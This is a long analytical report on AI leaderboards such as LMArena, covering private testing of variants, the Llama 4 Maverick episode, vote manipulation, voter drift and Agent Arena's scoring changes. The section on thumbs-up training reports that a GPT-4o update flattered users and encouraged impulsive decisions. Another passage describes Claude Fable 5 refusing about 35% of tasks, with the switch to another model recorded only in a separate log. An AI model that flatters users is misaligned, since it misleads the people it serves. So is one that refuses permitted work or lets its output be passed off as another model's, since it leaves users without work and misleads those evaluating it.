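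In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised some changes but disputed most of the charges.

### Testing many variants in private

To find out who was testing in private, Singh and colleagues collected battles from January to March 2025 and asked the codenamed models who had made them. They counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google. Adding the vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. Reka, a small company, had one, and academic labs had none. These counts are approximate because a model can name the wrong maker. They also cover an unusually busy period for Meta, which was about to release Llama 4.

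Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy that favored a few large developers. LMArena replied that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models, including vision models, for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues said Cohere had never tested privately before then and had entered four private variants on the main leaderboard as experiments for the study. Even if the rule is the same for everyone, it helps large developers most because they have more variants ready to test.

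### Why the best of several equal models looks better than it is

Suppose a developer enters N identical copies of a model and publishes only the highest score. The copies have the same true rating, but each measured rating is a little too high or too low because it comes from a limited number of votes. In near-even battles without ties, the standard error of a measured rating, s, is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

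With two copies, the measured ratings differ by 1.13 × s on average. The higher one is half that distance above their midpoint, and the midpoint is correct on average. Publishing the higher score therefore adds about 0.56 × s. For any number of copies,

expected published rating = true rating + c × s

where c is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Identical copies tested | c | Expected gain with 1,000 votes each | Expected gain with 3,000 votes each |
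|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

A gain of 10 points would matter at the top of the leaderboard, where 15 points separated first place from tenth in September 2026.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't rebut the criticism, because a developer that can hide the lower score benefits from that noise.

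The size of the benefit is also disputed. The revised version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The table gives 14 points for that case, and counting a third of the votes as ties would lower that to about 12, so LMArena's figure is plausible for identical models.

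However, developers usually test variants that differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting LMArena's reply, objects that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with luck. If ten variants have true ratings that typically vary by 30 points around their average, the top scorer after 3,000 votes each would be expected to score about 47 points above that average. About 45 of those points would reflect a real advantage with Arena's voters, and the other 2 would be luck.

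LMArena believes one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that the variant a developer chooses may be best only for Arena's users and prompts, and that a rival who enters only one model has no variants to choose from. They also entered two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. That difference is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but it doesn't show which version would have been more useful outside Arena.

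New votes gradually remove the part of the gain that comes from luck. If the best of ten identical copies is rated 10 points too high after 3,000 votes, the expected error would fall to 6 points by 5,000 votes and to 1 point by 30,000. If Arena left the first 3,000 votes out of the fit, the expected error would disappear at once, but the rating would be less precise for a while.

LMArena initially planned to mark a model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under a broader rule adopted on September 18, 2025, Arena labels the score of any model it tested anonymously before release "preliminary" until the model has received enough new votes. The label doesn't show how many other variants the developer tried.

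### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. A version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" had ranked second on Chatbot Arena with a rating of 1,417. Meta's announcement described it as an experimental chat version, but many readers assumed the score belonged to the model they could download.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". TechCrunch reported that month that the downloadable version entered the ranking in 32nd place.

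Choosing the luckiest of 27 equally good variants would add only about 13 to 22 points, which could hardly explain a difference of 30 places. Voters did prefer the experimental version's answers, and the main problem was that its rank was used to advertise a different model. The experimental version ranked fifth with style control on, so length and formatting seem to explain only a small part of the gap. Its cheerful tone may explain some of the rest, since LMArena's later correction for tone and emoji lowered its rating.

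Arena now has rules against testing one version of a model and releasing another. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as it stood in October 2026, a developer that wants an early-access score published at launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The developer must release the model within two weeks and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days. If the two versions turn out to differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public one. Developers may still tune a model to please Arena's voters, as long as they release that model.

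The April 2026 version of the policy also let a developer choose the system prompt (the hidden instructions) for the test of its public model. By October, Arena had removed the sentence that allowed this.

### Who gets the votes and the prompts

Every battle gives two developers a real user's prompt, and perhaps the user's vote on the answer. A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt sent to that model. Developers whose models ran on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data from their battles, according to Singh and colleagues. Private variants bring in more prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three.

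Singh and colleagues estimated how the data was divided:

- Proprietary models received 61.4%, including 20.4% for OpenAI and 19.2% for Google.
- The 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received 29.7%.
- The 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

LMArena objected that an earlier version of the paper implied open models had received only 8.8%, while its own figure was 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as open, since the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%.

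The totals also make the imbalance look larger than it was for a typical model. The 119 proprietary models received an average of 0.52% of the data each, compared with 0.36% for each open-weight model and 0.22% for each fully open-source one. OpenAI and Google received so much partly because they had many models on the site.

Arena also showed some models far more often than others. The largest share of a day's battles that any single model appeared in was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. These peaks exaggerate the usual difference. LMArena replied that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, as its policy stated. Extra battles don't raise a model's expected rating, because Arena weights the votes to correct for uneven sampling, but they do make the rating more precise and give the developer more data.

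That data can help a developer prepare for future votes because many prompts are repeated. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models. In an average month, about 20% of the prompts were exact or near duplicates of others. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

### What happens when models leave

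Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models in battles, many of them without notice. The official list of retired models had only 47 names. The practice affected 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones.

A retired model can still affect the ranking because its old votes remain in the fit. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among four models, with one kind of task dominating the first half and another the second. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but 20% on the second. When D left halfway through, the final order changed completely. D never got credit for the second task, which it was good at, and B kept credit for its earlier wins over D without facing it on the second task.

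Few real models are likely to reverse so sharply, so the simulation shows that removal can distort a ranking but doesn't measure how much it has distorted Arena's. There is also some evidence from real votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that removing an influential model and all its battles could reorder much of a leaderboard. Retirement is less drastic because it keeps the old votes.

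Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena has clearly adopted only the last.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | A developer may withdraw an unreleased model, and Arena gives the results of private tests only to the developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several variants, subject to the system's capacity |
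| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire a model that is unavailable or outdated, or that several developers beat at a lower price |
| Choose the pairs that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity" and user experience |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list of models retired from battles |

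### Training on arena conversations

To find out how much arena data could help a developer, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps. Arena battles supplied 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and the rest came from Cohere's data on following instructions, languages, mathematics and code.

They then had GPT-4o compare each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. They also gave each version MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

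| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the paper's widely quoted gain of 112%. If human votes had produced these win rates, the model would have risen by about 200 rating points. LMArena objected that the win rates came from Arena-Hard, a fixed test with an AI judge, and not from human votes. Scores on Arena-Hard tracked Arena's ranking closely at the time, but training a model to suit such prompts could weaken that relationship.

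The experiment shows that training on arena data helps a model answer arena prompts. It is weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that the gain is mostly overfitting, meaning that the model learned to do well on one test without gaining a general skill. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, so a model could get much better at answering real users' requests without scoring higher on MMLU. Testing the model on open-ended requests from people who don't use Arena would be a better check.

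Arena provided more direct evidence in October 2026, when it reported training image generators on 5 million of its own votes, combined with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on the live text-to-image ranking. Training that includes votes can therefore raise a model's rank with real voters, at least for images, but the result doesn't separate the effect of the votes from that of the explicit criteria.

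### Training on thumbs-up ratings

Developers also collect feedback in their own products, which have far more users than any arena. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing it three days later, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

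During this kind of training, a model receives a reward for each answer and learns to give answers that earn higher rewards. OpenAI combines several rewards, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Users can press thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them, so the new reward probably added to the flattery.

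Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which randomly gives people the old or the new version, also seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for flattery and trusted the positive results. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because, if people enjoy flattery, a flattering model will do well on a test of what they like, just as it does under the thumbs-up reward.

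OpenAI could not say how much of the change came from the feedback buttons. The update also included fresher data and changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI described the user feedback as a likely contributor, and its evidence does not support a stronger claim.

### Training on accepted and rejected code

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its completion model, Tab, on what programmers do with its suggestions. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), it describes a reward designed to teach the model when to stay silent. In its example, the model receives 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

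0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets a higher expected reward by showing the suggestion when p is above 25% and showing nothing when p is below 25%. This method needs feedback on the current version of the model, so Cursor releases new versions often. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. That speed was possible because Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day.

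The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of typing, the number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The improvement was mostly that programmers saw fewer suggestions they didn't want. For example, if they had accepted 30 of every 100 old suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to 49.

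This improvement is useful, and the reward should produce it, but Cursor measured success by the same behavior it rewarded. Programmers in the RealHumanEval study often deleted suggestions they had accepted, so a higher acceptance rate doesn't show that the code was better. Cursor also compared two released models. To credit the whole gain to the feedback, it would need to compare two versions that differed only in whether they were trained on that feedback.

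An arena's rankings might not reflect this improvement. Copilot Arena counts only accepted suggestions, so a model gets no credit for correctly suggesting nothing.

### How few votes can change first place

A handful of votes can also change a ranking. Huang and colleagues had to remove 0.003% of votes to change the top model, which would be about two votes in a dataset of 57,477. Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to adding and reversing votes. They estimated how strongly each vote affected the gap between two models, changed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings.

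| Dataset | Votes | Removals needed to change first place | Reversals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena sample | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
| Professional basketball, 50 teams or fewer | 109,892 | 24 | 15 |

Reversing a vote takes a win from one model and gives it to another, so it usually has at least twice the effect of removing the vote. In the Chatbot Arena sample, adding nine well-chosen votes was also enough to change first place. In the Vision Arena and WebDev Arena data, even adding votes equal to 5% of the total didn't change first place.

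These results are less alarming than they sound, because Oyarhoseini and colleagues could see every vote and chose the ones that mattered most. Random changes barely affected the overall order. If three votes can change first place, the top two models must have been almost exactly tied, and a confidence interval would already show that.

More votes also make a rating harder to move. In near-even battles, reversing one vote changes a model's rating by about 695 points divided by its number of votes. Claude Fable 5 had 27,189 votes in early September 2026 and led by two points, so reversing about 80 of those votes, or 0.3%, would have erased its lead. A model with 3,000 votes would lose two points after about nine reversals.

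Oyarhoseini and colleagues also used a stricter test that required the second model's whole confidence interval to end up above the first model's. This took about 13 times as many changes on average, but was still possible within the 5% limit on several datasets. Confidence intervals therefore protect readers from most accidental changes at the top, but less well from deliberate ones.

### Deliberate manipulation and Arena's filters

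Someone who wants to promote a model could try to recognize its answers despite the hidden names and vote for it whenever it appears. Singh and colleagues cite research showing that such attacks can be cheap. Betting markets on Arena's rankings give people a financial motive to manipulate votes.

Arena defends its rankings with filters for revealed identities and anomalous voting. Singh and colleagues also list automated checks for bots, limits on votes from one internet address, detection of malicious users and the removal of repeated prompts. In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters more consistently to all votes. The rankings changed very little, although Arena warned that scores could move more for models with few votes.

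That small change suggests that the votes caught by the stricter filtering had not determined many ranks. It can't show how many manipulated votes the filters missed, because a careful attacker would try to vote like an ordinary visitor. Arena could measure this by having a trusted team cast dishonest votes in a separate copy of the system. It could then publish the share that the filters caught without revealing how the filters work.

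Singh and colleagues also point out that Arena told developers their model's codename and when its private test began. This information could help a dishonest employee find the model and vote for it. A developer needs some way to identify its results, but Arena could withhold the codename until voting ends.

### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

Arena's customers include AI labs, the companies with the most to gain from a high rank. Its paid service, AI Evaluations, began in September 2025 and gives labs and other businesses detailed results from Arena users' feedback. By June 2026, the service's annual revenue rate was $100 million, according to Constantin. Customers pay by usage rather than by subscription, so that revenue is not guaranteed.

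In October 2026, Arena raised another $200 million in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) also lists Salesforce Ventures and Dell Technologies Capital among the investors.

There is no public evidence that a customer has bought a better rank, and selling one would damage the reputation that makes Arena's evaluations worth buying. The conflict of interest is more likely to affect Arena's rules. The two recommendations that would do most to stop developers from publishing only their best result are a strict limit on private variants and a requirement to publish every score. Either would make Arena less attractive to developers that want to test discreetly.

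Arena says that anyone can audit its leaderboard because it publishes a portion of the votes and the code that calculates the ratings. Outsiders can use these to check the arithmetic. But Singh and colleagues found that the released datasets leave out private battles, so an auditor can't see how many variants a developer tested or what the unpublished ones scored.

Arena also has a competing product, Max, a router that sends each task to one of several models. On October 12, 2026, Arena released a new version of Max and advertised frontier performance in Agent Arena at 37% lower cost than top models. Arena designs the rankings, sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, and uses the results to promote its own product.

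## Why a model's rank changed

A model's rank can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with training. For example, a coding model might move from eighth in one month's ranking to third in the next, just after its developer released a new version. The developer may be right to credit training on users' corrections, but the rise alone doesn't show that.

| Explanation | Example | Evidence that would support it |
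|---|---|---|
| The model | The new version writes better code | It beats the old version in the same weeks |
| Its competitors | Arena removed two models that were above it | Its rank moved but its rating didn't |
| The prompts | Users asked for more dashboards and fewer games | The rise disappears within each kind of prompt |
| The voters | People became stricter | Verdicts on frozen models changed too |
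| The scoring rule | Arena redefined a signal | Old sessions scored under the new rule show the same rise |
| Chance | The model's early votes were unlucky | The rise is within the margin of error |

Someone who asks which feedback caused the rise could also mean either which votes or signals moved the score or which training feedback improved the model. Anyone with the data and the formula can answer the first question by recalculating the score, but that won't show which training feedback improved the model. For example, if a developer trains a model on the code that programmers keep, the model may make fewer mistakes and users may complain less. Agent Arena's measure of praise against complaint would then rise, even though the developer never used complaints in training.

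### Competitors, hidden substitutes and luck

The simplest reason a model's rank changes is that other models join or leave the ranking. On November 19, 2026, Arena added Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra to the text ranking, so every model rated below all three dropped three places. A competitor can also take an extra place when a model that is already listed is added at another setting. According to Releasebot, GPT-6.1 Sol joined Agent Arena at its medium setting on November 12, about six weeks after the maximum setting. When Arena removed Muse Spark from the Code Arena ranking on June 18, the models below it moved up.

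A change in the system behind a single model name is harder to notice. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes tests in which Claude Fable 5 declined a task and Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and the switch appeared only in a separate log entry. Artificial Analysis counted Opus 4.8's answers, so its score combined the results of two models. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

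On July 12, Arena also recalculated Fable 5's scores for code, vision, documents and search using only votes from July 1 onward. Arena gave no reason in its changelog, so the entry doesn't show whether the model itself had changed. A chart of Fable 5's rating in any of these categories before and after July 12 compares two different sets of votes.

A model's rating can also change when the mix of prompts changes. Suppose a model wins 60% of its battles on game prompts and 45% on dashboard prompts. If half the prompts are for games, it wins 52.5% overall, which puts it 17 points above an average opponent. If only a fifth are for games, it wins 48% and is 14 points below. Holding the mix of prompts fixed in the calculation would remove this 31-point drop. Whether Arena should do that depends on the ranking's purpose, since a ranking for today's users ought to reflect what they ask for today.

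Luck matters most for new models. Claude Fable 5.1 entered the September text ranking with 2,906 votes and a margin of error of 11 points. If further votes reduce that margin to 5, the margin on the change in its rating is √(11² − 5²), or about 10 points, because the later rating includes the earlier votes. Luck alone could therefore move the model by 10 points in either direction, and a drop of that size would lower it several places. A launch-day rating from AutoEval can also change because human votes replace the predicted ones. Even in its live voting, Arena describes models within 5 points of each other as statistically indistinguishable.

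### Voters who became harder to please

People may also judge the same answers differently over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for this in Chatbot Arena's public record from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only battles between two frozen models, such as dated OpenAI snapshots and models with published weights, and excluded names like "chatgpt-4o-latest", which can point to a new version at any time. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

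They then compared each pair with itself over time by fitting

chance of "both are bad" = constant for the pair + β × months since May 2023

The constant accounts for how good the two models are, so β measures only how verdicts on the same pair changed. β was 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs were compared at least 50 times in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. For all fourteen, voters rejected both answers more often in the later period, and the overall share of such votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

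Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. The stronger model won about two thirds of decisive votes, and that share showed no trend in 2024 (0.00 points a month). Given the uncertainty, it could have changed by up to 1.9 points either way over that year's 7.4 months of data, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The additional "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes, and the share of ordinary ties stayed the same.

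The stronger model's share did fall in 2023, by as much as 9 points in the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, and it leveled off around December.

#### The same people became stricter

The same pattern could appear if later visitors were harder to please than the early enthusiasts. Chen and colleagues therefore followed individual voters, using the scrambled internet addresses that identify them in the record.

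| Votes compared, always on the same pair of models | Rise in "both are bad" per month |
|---|---|
| All voters | 1.71 points |
| All voters, 2024 only | 1.91 points |
| The same voter, seen over at least a month | 1.90 points |
| The same voter judging the same pair more than a month apart | 2.30 points |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 points |

The fourth row is the strictest comparison, but it uses only 11,642 votes, and its 95% interval is about 1 to 3.6 points. People in an office or household can also share an internet address. Still, the rise is just as large within the 24,508 addresses in the third row, so a change in who voted can't fully explain it.

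Newcomers were also stricter from their first recorded vote, which suggests that they had formed their expectations elsewhere. A single impressive answer didn't seem to change a voter's standard, since people who had seen a strong model in one battle were no more likely to reject both answers in the next.

#### Other possible causes

Harder prompts are the most plausible alternative explanation for the rise. Adjusting for language, difficulty, length and several other features of the prompts reduced the rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points. For easy, single-message English prompts, the rise was 1.30 points. But the record doesn't include the prompts' text, and someone who judges the same pair again months later has probably asked something different. Under one common assumption, unrecorded features could explain the entire rise only if a full description of the prompts predicted these votes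 about twelve times as well as the recorded features do. That seems unlikely for a yes-or-no verdict, but nobody can check it without the text.

A company can also change how it hosts a frozen model, for example by giving it new hidden instructions. Chen and colleagues used changes in answer length as a warning sign of this and found that length was stable for only 8 of the 40 models they checked. When both models in a pair were among those 8, "both are bad" votes still rose by 1.16 points a month. Changes to the website don't explain the rise either, since votes kept rising in the periods between those changes.

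The study gives good evidence that voters became harder to please, but it doesn't show why. The average rating of the models on the site rose by 245 points, almost in a straight line, so the effect of voters getting used to better AI would look the same in the data as the effect of anything else that grew steadily over those months. Voters may also have become better at spotting mistakes without expecting more. The data end in August 2024, so they don't show whether standards kept rising at the same pace after that.

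#### How stricter voters can move a rating

This matters for rankings because Arena has usually counted "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger of two models wins 70% of decisive votes, and every other vote is "both are bad". If those make up 15.5% of votes, the stronger model is credited with

0.845 × 70% + 0.155 × 50% = 66.9%

which is a lead of about 122 rating points. If they make up 23.3%, its credit falls to 65.3% and its lead to about 110 points. Neither model has changed, and people who pick a winner still choose the stronger one just as often.

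The gaps between models can shrink unevenly because models collect their votes at different times, and this can change their order. Suppose two equally good models each won 70% of their decisive votes against the same reference model, one only in the earlier period and the other only in the later one. The model with the earlier votes would be rated 12 points higher. Battles between the two would reduce this error, and so would votes from periods when both were on the site.

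The effect on the whole ranking was probably small. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the ratings from decisive votes alone, the new ratings had a 0.999 correlation with the originals. But the models in their data were spread over a wide range, so the high correlation doesn't rule out changes of a few points among close rivals.

Chen and colleagues offer a correction for judgments of whether an answer is good enough. For each of 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes, they estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that didn't include the model, then subtracted that change from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Without the correction, 17 of the 18 models would have seemed to be getting worse.

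A platform can use this method if it keeps some frozen models in its battles. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing the uncorrected figures as well. If people now need more from an AI model, a measure of current satisfaction should show it.

### How Agent Arena changed its scoring in 2026

Agent Arena started in June with five signals, three of which Arena has since changed or removed.

| Date | Before | After |
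|---|---|---|
| September 30 | Steerability measured how often an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it | It covers every turn that Arena can judge |
| October 12 | Bash recovery measured how many attempts an agent needed after a failed command | Bash reliability measures failures per command |
| November 18 | Tool hallucination penalized an agent for calling a tool that didn't exist | Arena no longer counts it |
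| November 18 | Scores were relative to the average model | Scores are relative to a set of established models |

Arena says many models shifted when it redefined the bash signal. It also promised to recalculate past scores for both bash and steerability, which would let readers separate the effect of a new rule from the effect of new sessions:

total change = change from applying the new rule to the old sessions + change from old to new sessions under the new rule

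Suppose a model scored +4 in September under the old rule and +6 in October under the new one. Under the new rule, the September sessions would have given +7. The rule change therefore raised the score by 3 points, and the new sessions lowered it by 1. A reader who sees only +4 and +6 would think the model had improved by 2 points.

Readers also need a current description of the rule. Arena's help page for Agent Mode, last updated on November 18, still defined steerability by what happens after a correction. It also gave two definitions of bash reliability, including the old count of retries.

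Vote-based rankings have had similar changes. In July 2025, Arena strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which limits the number of votes kept for the most common prompts and removes about 10% of all votes. That October, it removed prompts that merely looked like code from the coding category and applied the new rule to past votes, so a model's coding rank could change without any new votes.

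#### What anchoring does

Before November 18, a new competitor could change every other model's score in Agent Arena. Suppose three models succeed in 70%, 60% and 50% of sessions. The average is 60%, so the middle model scores 0. If a fourth model joins with a success rate of 80%, the average rises to 65% and the middle model's score falls to −5, although its success rate is still 60%.

Anchoring prevents this by measuring every model against the same established ones, which makes scores easier to compare over time. If the original three models were the anchors, the middle one would still score 0 after the new model was added. But it would drop from second place to third, because a model's rank depends on which other models are in the ranking.

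Anchors could also correct for changes in users. Approving a finished task, much like voting "both are bad", means judging whether the work is good enough, so stricter users would lower every model's approval rate. Subtracting the anchors' average would remove the shared part of that decline, as Chen and colleagues did with frozen models. This works only if the anchors stay the same and keep handling new sessions. The November 18 announcement doesn't name the anchor models or say whether they are frozen.

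### Why scoring only the mistakes was misleading

The old steerability signal could favor the worse model. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 turns, and users correct every mistake they make. Agent A makes a mistake in 10% of its turns and fixes 60% of them. Agent B makes a mistake in 40% and fixes 80%.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in 1,000 turns | 100 | 400 |
| Mistakes fixed | 60 | 320 |
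| Mistakes left | 40 | 80 |
| Share of mistakes fixed | 60% | 80% |
| Turns with no mistake left | 96% | 92% |

B scores better on the old measure, but it leaves twice as many mistakes and its users have to write four times as many corrections. Arena gave much the same reason for changing the measure. Under the old one, a model had more chances to pass if it made more mistakes, and it earned no credit for getting things right the first time.

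Comparing agents only on the turns where they made a mistake can also mislead readers who care only about how well an agent fixes mistakes. Random assignment makes the agents' tasks equally hard on average, but the tasks on which they make mistakes may still differ in difficulty. A careless agent may make mistakes on easy tasks that a careful agent gets right, and because those mistakes are easier to fix, the careless agent can seem better at fixing them.

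Suppose two agents each take 1,000 turns, half easy and half hard. Both fix 90% of their mistakes on easy turns and 50% on hard ones, so they are equally good at fixing mistakes at each difficulty level.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on easy turns | 10 | 150 |
| Mistakes on hard turns | 90 | 250 |
| Easy mistakes fixed | 9 | 135 |
| Hard mistakes fixed | 45 | 125 |
| Share of all mistakes fixed | 54% | 65% |

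B looks 11 points better only because more of its mistakes were easy to fix. Random assignment made the two sets of 1,000 turns comparable, but selecting only the turns with mistakes undid that, and collecting more sessions wouldn't remove the bias.

Bash recovery had the same flaw because it covered only sessions in which a command had failed. An agent that rarely failed, but did so on difficult commands, could score worse than one that constantly mistyped simple commands and corrected them at once. The old rule also counted any later successful command as a recovery, even if it was unrelated to the failure.

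The new definitions are better because flawless work now counts, but they don't restore the full protection of random assignment. An agent's behavior still affects how many commands it runs, and it may affect which turns Arena can judge. Giving every assigned session one outcome, such as whether any serious mistake remained at the end, would avoid this problem but discard much of the detail Arena gets from individual turns and commands.

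### From a change in signals to a change in rank

Removing a signal can reverse the order of two models even without new feedback. In this example, model X is good at most things but often calls tools that don't exist.

| Signal | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 8 | 3 |
| Praise against complaint | 6 | 3 |
| Steerability | 4 | 3 |
| Bash | 2 | 3 |
| Tool hallucination | −10 | 3 |
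| Average of all five | 2 | 3 |
| Average without tool hallucination | 5 | 3 |

Y ranks above X when all five signals count. Removing the last signal puts X ahead, even though X still invents tools as often as before.

Arena retired the signal in November because leading models now rarely make this mistake, so the actual change probably had less effect at the top. If two models score equally on a signal, removing it can't reverse their order. It only widens the gap between their averages by a quarter, because Arena divides the same total difference by four instead of five.

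While the rule stays the same, a change in a model's score divides neatly among the signals:

change in score = ¼ × (change in task completion + change in praise + change in steerability + change in bash reliability)

If a model gains 8 points on task completion and 8 on steerability, and nothing else changes, each signal contributes 2 points and the score rises by 4. The contributions always add up to the total change in score.

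A change in rank can't be divided between the signals this way. Suppose the model was 3 points behind a rival whose score stays the same. The 4-point gain puts it 1 point ahead and moves it up one place, but either signal's contribution alone would have left it 1 point behind. Each signal therefore seems to account for none of the change in rank if we add its contribution to the old score, and for all of it if we subtract its contribution from the new score.

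The answer also depends on the rival's score. If the rival had lost 2 points over the same period, an improvement on either signal alone would have been enough to pass it. It is clearer to report how much each signal added to the model's score, and then which models the total was enough to pass. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, would instead average over every order in which the changes might have happened and give each signal half a place. That divides the credit, but neither signal would have moved the model half a place by itself.

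Arena could run a similar check on its vote rankings by refitting the ratings without the votes from converted direct chats. This would show how much those votes affected a model's rating, but not why the model got them.

### Testing one source of training feedback

To find out whether a source of feedback improved a model, a developer has to build a version without it. Researchers call this an ablation. OpenAI couldn't say how much the thumbs-up ratings had contributed to GPT-4o's flattery because its update had changed several things at once. A better test would work as follows:

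1. Start with one model and train two versions, with and without the feedback, keeping everything else the same, including the amount of training.
2. Give both versions the same harness and instructions.
3. Assign them to users at random during the same period, with the names hidden.
4. Score both under the same rule.

Users, prompts, competitors and scoring rules can still change during the test, but they change for both versions. Chance can still affect the result, and the developer can reduce its effect by collecting more votes.

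Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran a similar experiment on Chatbot Arena to find out which reward models, the systems that score answers during training, produce chatbots that people prefer. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models then scored the same answers. For each prompt and reward model, the answer it scored highest became the good example, and a lower-scoring answer became the bad one.

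Frick and colleagues trained nine versions of Llama, each on a different reward model's examples, to make the good answers more likely and the bad ones less likely. From September 10 to 16, 2024, these versions and three unaltered Llama models competed only against one another in blind battles, and users cast 12,190 votes. The table shows some of the results.

| Reward model used in training | Rating | 95% interval |
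|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1,216 | 1,206–1,226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1,209 | 1,199–1,219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1,204 | 1,194–1,212 |
| None (the original Llama 3.1 8B) | 1,178 | 1,168–1,187 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1,173 | 1,163–1,182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1,172 | 1,163–1,180 |

The best version scored 38 points above the original, too large a gap to be explained by chance in the votes. Four of the nine versions scored slightly below the original, but within the margin of error. The same prompts and candidate answers could therefore help a great deal or not at all, depending on which answers the reward model favored. The largest reward model produced the lowest score, and the smaller InternLM2 reward model did better than the larger one.

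Frick and colleagues found that among the leading reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, the main test at the time, went with lower ratings from real voters. How often a reward model agreed with individual human votes predicted those ratings better.

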